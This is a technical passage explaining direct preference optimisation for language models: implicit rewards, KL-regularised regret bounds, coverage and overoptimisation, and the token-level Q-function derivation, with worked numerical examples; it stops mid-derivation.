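# Direct preference optimisation as implicit reward learning, and the conditions for its regret guarantees

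## What is direct preference optimisation, and what does regret measure?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which one a human or AI annotator preferred. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for a complex and often unstable training procedure. The trained model's probabilities, compared with those of the model before training, amount to a score for every response, which is the idea behind the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

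DPO is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe the usual order in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Supervised fine-tuning on curated examples teaches the model to answer instructions, and preference training then shifts which answers it gives. Developers use preference methods for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, they also train directly on the result of that check.

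Theorists have studied how far a model trained in this way can fall short of the best one available, and how many comparisons it takes to get close. Their results are bounds on a quantity called regret.

### Policies, preferences and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward, this assignment of probabilities is called a policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The original argument for DPO ignores this sequence and treats the whole response as one action, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the one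 that came out of supervised fine-tuning.

To get from comparisons to numbers, the theory relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

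If a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, the model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators will choose A, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The odds of choosing A are then about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds is 1, the difference in reward. With a difference of 3, the share rises to 95 in 100. Adding ten to both rewards does not change the predictions, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

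### The regularised objective

A policy that simply chased reward could drift far from the model that developers started with and lose what that model had learned. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

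averaged over prompts as well. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ splits its probability evenly between A and B, a policy that chooses A nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.37, and one that always chooses A has a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The divergence is infinite if $\pi$ ever produces a response to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives no probability at all.

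Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy. The KL-regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. Its maximiser is $\pi^*_\beta$. In the two-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, always choosing A scores $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, while choosing A nine times in ten scores 0.716. The maximiser chooses A about 88% of the time and scores 0.717. So the best policy under $J_\beta$ deliberately gives the worse response now and then.

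### Two stages, or one loss

Before DPO, the usual way to pursue this objective was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$, a separate network that scores responses, by maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry. With $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they choose $\hat r$ to maximise

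$$\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

They then replace $r^*$ with $\hat r$ in $J_\beta$ and improve the language model by reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Wang and colleagues say this pipeline contributed to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, but note that it keeps four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward) and that the policy must generate new responses at every gradient step.

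DPO keeps the likelihood and drops the separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y_w) - r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with the average running over the preference pairs. Compared with the reward-model likelihood, the only change is that $r_\pi$, the implicit reward, stands where $r$ stood. An algebraic identity between a reward function and the policy that maximises $J_\beta$ for it justifies the swap. When training begins at the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Large changes in probability can correspond to quite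 modest differences in implicit reward.

### Regret, with and without the penalty

Regret, or suboptimality, is the gap between the value of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the value of a better one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, measure it on the regularised objective, as

$$\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi).$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures regret without the penalty. It bounds $J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\tilde\pi$ is any comparison policy. In the example, the policy that chooses A nine times in ten has a regret of only 0.001 under $J_\beta$ with $\beta = 0.5$, but its true reward is 0.1 lower than that of a policy that always chooses A.

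Regularised regret has a second reading, which Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states for sequential decisions in general: it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the learned policy from $\pi^*_\beta$. To have low regret under $J_\beta$ is therefore to be close to one particular distribution over responses. Whether that distribution earns much reward is a separate matter, and it depends on $\beta$:

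| $\beta$ | Probability of A under $\pi^*_\beta$ | True reward that $\pi^*_\beta$ loses against always choosing A | Regret of the untrained $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under $J_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.43 |

With $\beta = 5$ the untrained model already has a regret of about 0.02, because the penalty keeps the best policy close to it. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns that under strong enough regularisation the reference policy may reach the target accuracy without any data. A small regularised regret is informative only if $\beta$ is small enough for the best policy to differ from the reference.

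A small $\beta$ also carries a guarantee over from one kind of regret to the other. Subtract the two definitions, drop the learned policy's own penalty (which is never negative), and the result is

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J_\beta(\tilde\pi) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The bracket is at most the regularised regret, and the last term shrinks with $\beta$. How small $\beta$ must be depends on how improbable the comparison policy's responses are under the reference. If $\tilde\pi$ always gives one response to which $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ assigns a probability of one in a million, the last term is $13.8\,\beta$. If that response instead has 200 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference, the term is about $139\,\beta$, or 14 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference of 14 means near-certain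 preference, so the inequality can be too loose to be of much use for long responses. Liu's version for a uniform reference policy has the same form. The two optima differ by at most $\beta H \log|\mathcal{A}|$, where $H$ is the effective number of steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions at each step.

### Reading a sample-complexity bound

A sample-complexity bound gives a number of examples $n$ that is enough to bring regret below a target $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Equivalently, it bounds the regret that remains after $n$ examples. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives both forms for an algorithm that learns from whole sequences of $H$ steps, each with a single score at the end. Regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, or equivalently about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ sequences suffice,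 where $C$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. Halving the target regret thus takes four times the data. The leading terms stay the same when Bradley-Terry comparisons replace the scores. Such bounds usually omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the need for data grows but seldom how many comparisons a developer should buy.

For DPO itself, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) contains a theorem of the typical form. The setting is one where users correct a model's drafts, and the edited text counts as preferred to the original. A sufficient number of examples is of order

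$$\frac{C \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\, s^2\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $C$ is again a coverage coefficient, and $s$ is the slope of the logistic curve $\sigma$ at the largest gap in implicit reward that the analysis allows. The slope can outweigh all the other factors, since $1/s^2$ rises from 16 at a gap of zero to over 22,000 at a gap of 5. When one response is far better than the other, annotators nearly always agree, and their agreement gives little information about how much better it is. The theorem also assumes realisability, meaning that the candidates include $\pi^*_\beta$.

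Some bounds on the amount of data needed grow only as $1/\varepsilon$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) presents the first such result for regularised problems in which each prompt calls for a single choice, with a leading term of order $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ once $\varepsilon$ is small. Ignoring other factors, at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that term is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for $1/\varepsilon^2$. This saving applies only to the regularised objective. Liu studies an easier setting than DPO's, with known rewards and a learner free to test any action in any state, and finds that the data needed grows as $1/(\varepsilon \max\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$. Someone who wants to get within $\varepsilon$ of the unregularised optimum, which maximises true reward, has to set $\beta$ below $\varepsilon$, and the rate then returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

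### Offline data and data collected during training

Basic DPO is an offline method. The preference pairs exist before training starts, and the model gets no feedback on anything it writes afterwards. Theorists often assume that both responses in each pair came from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but in practice they may come from other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, cite UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on this dataset cannot compute how probable the responses were under the models that wrote them.

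In each round of the online version, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator compares them, the pair joins the dataset, and another run of DPO produces the next model. Regret can then also mean the total shortfall of all the policies used over $T$ rounds, as in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026). Dividing that total by $T$ gives the policies' average regret, which is comparable to an offline bound on a single policy, though the two describe different experiments.

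"Regret" has another meaning in this literature. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people comparing two stretches of behaviour prefer the one that departs less from optimal decisions, and they call that departure regret. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, and note in a footnote that their usage differs from the standard one. Regret in this sense is part of a hypothesis about how annotators judge, whereas the regret in a guarantee is a property of a trained policy and makes sense whichever account of annotators is right.

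### What a guarantee has to establish

A regret bound for DPO must connect a finite set of comparisons to the text that the trained model will write. It first relies on the identity behind the loss, which lets the implicit reward stand in for a reward function. Without this identity, a low loss would have no bearing on $J_\beta$. The bound then needs a statistical argument that the implicit reward is close to the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on responses like those in the data. Maximum likelihood guarantees this closeness if Bradley-Terry holds and the policy class is rich enough.

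That accuracy must also carry over to the responses the trained model generates, and the comparisons may not ensure that it does. Suppose the example prompt had a third possible response, C, which no annotator saw. No term of the DPO loss involves C, so its implicit reward could be wrong by any amount, and the trained model may still give it substantial probability. Whether this can happen depends on which responses the data cover. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting failure, overoptimisation, as a fall in true quality while the score under the learned reward keeps rising. Barla and colleagues observed a decline of this kind with DPO on every base model they tried. The trained model's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. Validation loss measures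 accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, so it can stay low while the model's own answers get worse.

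## In what sense does the trained model contain a reward?

The DPO loss is derived from an exact formula for the policy that maximises $J_\beta$. Solving that formula for the reward recovers the reward that any such policy maximises. This algebra alone does not show whether a model trained on a real dataset contains the reward behind the annotators' choices.

### The best policy for a given reward

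For a single prompt $x$, the regularised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r^*(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Since $r^* = \beta \log \exp(r^*/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

This would be $-\beta$ times a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one over all responses. They add up to

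$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta),$$

known as the partition function. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta), \qquad \pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*_\beta$ is the only maximiser, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z(x)$. For any other policy, the objective is below this maximum by $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from $\pi^*_\beta$. This gap is the second reading of regularised regret given earlier.

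Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one poor, one fair and one good, and let $\beta = 1$:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| True reward $r^*$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$ | 0.500 | 1.087 | 0.739 |
| Optimal probability $\pi^*_\beta$ | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
| Implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | −0.844 | 0.156 | 1.156 |

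The third row adds up to $Z = 2.326$, so the optimal policy scores $\log Z = 0.844$. The reference policy scores 0.6. A policy that always gave the good response would score −0.30, because its divergence of 2.30 exceeds its reward of 2.

The formula is older than DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* credits several earlier works, starting with Peters and Schaal's 2007 work on reward-weighted regression. Rafailov and colleagues call the solution well known and trace it to Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and a 2018 tutorial by Levine. One of the credited works, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), trains a policy by supervised learning on recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ estimates how much better the action was than average. For language models, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $\pi^*_\beta$ as a Bayesian posterior,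 with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r^*/\beta)$ as the evidence. DPO's contribution was to substitute the formula, solved for the reward, into the likelihood of the preferences.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward of $\pi^*_\beta$. The second is out of reach in practice, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$:

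$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

Replacing $\pi^*_\beta$ with the model being trained and taking the negative log-likelihood gives the DPO loss. In the example, the implicit rewards of the good and fair responses differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. They also cancel under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a token-level version, in which the value of the starting state cancels instead.

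The missing term contains no information that comparisons could have supplied. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*_\beta$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, and it is the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. The rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) therefore both lead to the implicit rewards in the table.

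A response has an implicit reward of zero when the policy and the reference give it the same probability. The true reward that corresponds to this zero differs from prompt to prompt, so if a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and a response to another has 0.5, we can't conclude which is better written. Even for one prompt, the implicit rewards depend on the alternatives. An excellent fourth response with some reference probability would raise $Z$ and lower the implicit reward of each of the other three by the same amount.

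A response with a higher implicit reward can still have a lower probability. The optimal policy in the example gives the fair response more often than the good one (0.467 against 0.318), although annotators would prefer the good one 73% of the time. This happens because the reference policy makes the fair response four times as likely as the good one, and a reward difference of 1 at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the good response by only 2.7. The good response becomes the more likely of the two when $\beta$ falls below about 0.72. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats such cases as a flaw in the derivation of DPO, which it says tacitly assumes that the optimal policy gives each preferred response more probability than the rejected one. The algebra above does not need this assumption, because the preference probability depends on the ratios of the optimal policy's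 probabilities to the reference policy's, and these ratios are correct in the example. The objection does establish that ranking responses by their probability under the optimal policy can contradict the annotators, which ranking them by implicit reward cannot do.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

So far the policy has been the optimal one for the true reward. A similar-sounding statement holds for any policy at all. Take any $\bar\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference, and define $\bar r = \beta \log(\bar\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The formula for the best policy under $\bar r$ gives

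$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\bar r/\beta) = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\bar\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \bar\pi,$$

which already adds up to one. So $\bar\pi$ maximises the regularised objective for its own implicit reward. Huang and colleagues prove this as a lemma for a broad family of penalties.

This property carries no information about a policy's quality. A policy that gives the poor, fair and good responses with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has implicit rewards of about 0.47, −0.98 and −0.69. It is optimal for a reward that puts the poor response first, but its regret under the true $J_\beta$ is 0.79. A model trained on accidentally reversed labels would also be optimal for its own implicit reward. In this sense every language model is "secretly a reward model", including one with no preference training.

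The property is still useful because it holds without assumptions about data or annotators. Regret proofs can treat a trained policy as the exact solution of a regularised problem, so they only have to account for the difference between its implicit reward and $r^*$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses the property to extend an analysis of bias corrections from separate reward models to DPO, where the reward exists only once training has finished. The correction acts on the implicit reward, and the corrected policy is the regularised optimum for the corrected reward.

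### Penalties other than KL

The link between policy and reward does not depend on the logarithm in particular. An $f$-divergence measures the distance between two policies as the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from the reference, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The KL divergence in $J_\beta$ is the case $f(u) = u \log u$. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced it with other choices of $f$ and showed that, under a condition on $f$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

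$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + Z_f(x).$$

The shift $Z_f(x)$ again depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. For KL, $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so the marginal gain $r - \beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must equal the same number, $Z_f(x)$, for every response with positive probability. For a response with zero probability, the marginal gain may be lower than $Z_f(x)$ by any amount, because the policy has no probability there to take away. Wang and colleagues represent this gap by an extra term for each response, which does not cancel. Their condition rules out the gap by requiring $f'$ to be undefined at zero as well as invertible.

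| Penalty | $f'(u)$ | At $u = 0$ | Does the formula always hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in $J_\beta$ | $\log u + 1$ | undefined | yes |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ | $-1/u$ | undefined | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | undefined | yes |
| Chi-squared ($\chi^2$), $f(u) = \tfrac12(u-1)^2$ | $u - 1$ | −1 | no |

In the first three rows, $f'$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to a response that had none always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward. The optimal policy therefore gives every response some probability. Under $\chi^2$, $f'$ stays finite at zero, and the optimal policy gives zero probability to a response whose reward is low enough.

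In the three-response example, with a $\chi^2$ penalty and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal probabilities of the poor, fair and good responses are 0, 0.64 and 0.36, and the formula returns rewards of −0.5, 0.3 and 1.3. The difference between good and fair is still 1, but the difference between fair and poor is now 0.8. The policy would be the same if the true reward of the poor response were −10, so it does not show how bad that response is. The policy is still optimal for the rewards (−0.5, 0.3, 1.3), so a policy can be optimal for its own implicit reward even when that reward misstates the true one. Huang and colleagues restore the link between the policy and the true reward by adding a KL term to the $\chi^2$ penalty, which changes $f'$ to $u + \log u$. They build a training method on this change.

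### Does training recover the true reward?

Under KL regularisation, the optimal policy determines $r^*$ up to an additive constant for each prompt, and every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Neither fact implies that a model trained on a finite set of comparisons contains the true reward, because that depends on how well training estimated it.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss has a single minimising policy if the sampling distribution and the reference both give every response positive probability. When annotators follow Bradley-Terry, that policy is $\pi^*_\beta$, since only the correct reward differences predict every preference probability correctly. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also assumes realisability, which real networks may fail to satisfy. Even under this assumption, it notes, some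 parameter changes leave the implicit-reward difference of every compared pair unchanged, so comparisons cannot detect them.

A dataset that omits some responses leaves more open. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor does not change the loss on that pair. Suppose annotators compare the poor response with the fair one so many times that their difference in reward is known exactly, and nobody ever sees the good response. The following policies then have identical losses:

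| Policy | Probabilities (poor, fair, good) | Implicit rewards (poor, fair, good) |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi^*_\beta$ | 0.215, 0.467, 0.318 | −0.84, 0.16, 1.16 |
| Poor and fair halved | 0.107, 0.234, 0.659 | −1.54, −0.54, 1.89 |
| Poor and fair times 1.4 | 0.301, 0.654, 0.045 | −0.51, 0.49, −0.81 |

All three have the correct difference of 1 between fair and poor. The last one ranks the good response below the poor one.

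This kind of mistake can happen even when the right policy is among the candidates. Huang and colleagues construct a case with $n$ comparisons and two rare responses, each with reference probability $1/(2n)$. Two candidate reward functions, one of them true, disagree only about which rare response is excellent and which is worthless. For large $n$, about 13.5% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both functions fit these datasets equally well, so DPO may return the policy for the wrong one.

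Sampling noise adds to the uncertainty even for responses that annotators do compare. Out of 100 comparisons between the good and fair responses, the good one should win about 73, give or take 4. The estimated difference in reward is 0.80 with 69 wins and 1.21 with 77. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the model can learn the size of a reward difference only by generalising from other pairs and prompts.

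Researchers have mostly tested how well the implicit reward generalises by checking how often it scores the preferred response higher in pairs that were not in the training data. They usually compare it with an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained both on the same summarisation data in the same order, and the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy across three model sizes and four random seeds.

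Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the implicit reward and an explicitly trained reward model were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy there was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst, so it still carried much of the same information.

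*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, shows a wider gap. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a model trained with DPO, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best explicit reward model of similar size reached 70.0%. The models also differ in their training data, so the 15-point gap does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an implicit reward.

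Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data, with the same loss and from the same initial model. One candidate explanation for the implicit model's weaker performance was that it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but did not generate a single correct route. Its score depends on how much training has raised a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a correct route can score highly and still be very unlikely to be generated.

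They support the explanation that implicit rewards depend more than explicit ones on the particular tokens in a response. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In their experiments, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

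All these accuracy figures measure whether two responses are ranked in the right order, but $\pi^*_\beta$ also depends on the size of the difference between their rewards. A model could rank every pair correctly and still have differences twice as large as they should be, which would make its policy too extreme. High accuracy is also not always attainable. With noisy labels for the good and fair responses, even ranking by the true reward would match the annotators' labels only 73% of the time.

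The quality of the implicit reward matters most when developers use it to produce more training data, as in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). Lin and colleagues measured the effect with Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters. After one round of DPO, it won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Two more rounds raised that to 11.1% with labels from its own implicit reward, and to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model.

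## When is the trained model also a Q-function?

The derivation so far treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains on the choice of each token. Rafailov and colleagues removed this mismatch by rederiving DPO with each token as a separate action. In their version, the model's scores for the possible next tokens act as a Q-function, which gives the total future reward from taking an action in a state.

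### Text generation as a series of decisions

In the token-level decision process, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending $a_t$ to $s_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$. The process starts at the prompt, $s_0$, and stops at a terminal state $s_T$ when the model produces its end-of-text token. Each action has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and these rewards add up to the reward of the response, $r^*(x,y)$.

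*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this addition an explicit assumption. The assumption doesn't restrict the possible rewards for finished responses, because the state before the last token contains all the earlier text, so the whole reward can be assigned to the last token. Standard RLHF does this, since its reward model scores only complete responses.

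Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value of the regularised objective that any policy can obtain from state $s$ onwards, with $V^*(s_T) = 0$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the reward for token $a$ plus the value of the state it leads to. The two functions satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}), \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\exp\big(Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta\big).$$

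The second equation is the previous section's result applied to a single token. Choosing a distribution over next tokens is the same problem as choosing one over responses, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward, and the maximum has the form $\beta \log Z$ as before. The equations are "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest $Q^*$ as $\beta$ approaches zero. The maximiser also has the familiar form:

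$$\pi^*_\beta(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and substituting the first Bellman equation gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The difference $Q^* - V^*$ is the advantage of the token. When these terms are added over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values survive, and the last is zero:

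$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The sum on the right is the implicit reward of the response, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. $V^*(s_0)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The token-level derivation therefore gives the same DPO loss and trained model as the original derivation.

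### A response of two tokens

Suppose the model first writes A or B and then C or D. The reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/2 at both steps, and $\beta = 1$. The response AC receives a reward of 2 at its last token, and the other three responses receive a reward of 0.

Working backwards, we get a value of $\log(\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12) = 1.43$ after A and 0 after B, so the value at the prompt is $\log(\tfrac12 e^{1.43} + \tfrac12 e^0) = 0.95$. The optimal policy writes A 81% of the time and follows it with C 88% of the time.

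| Response | True reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| AD | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| BC | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| BD | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Each sum is the true reward minus 0.95. The token A has no reward of its own, but its log-ratio is positive because the good response is still possible after it. AD and BC are equally bad overall, but the log-ratios place the mistake at the second token in AD and at the first in BC. After B, both choices are worth the same, so the log-ratio is zero for both.

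The log-ratios are not the original token rewards, and comparing complete responses could not recover those rewards. If A earned 1 immediately, and C then earned 1 more and D lost 1, all four totals would stay the same, and so would the preferences, the optimal policy and every number in the table.

This change is an instance of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It replaces $r(s_t,a_t)$ with $r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, and it never changes which policy is optimal. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1 after A and 0 everywhere else. The log-ratio is the true token reward shaped with $\Phi = V^*$. With this choice, each token's reward already includes its effect on everything that follows, so the best token can be found without looking ahead. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level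 reward up to potential-based shaping.

### What exactly is the Q-function?

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula for the optimal policy can be written as

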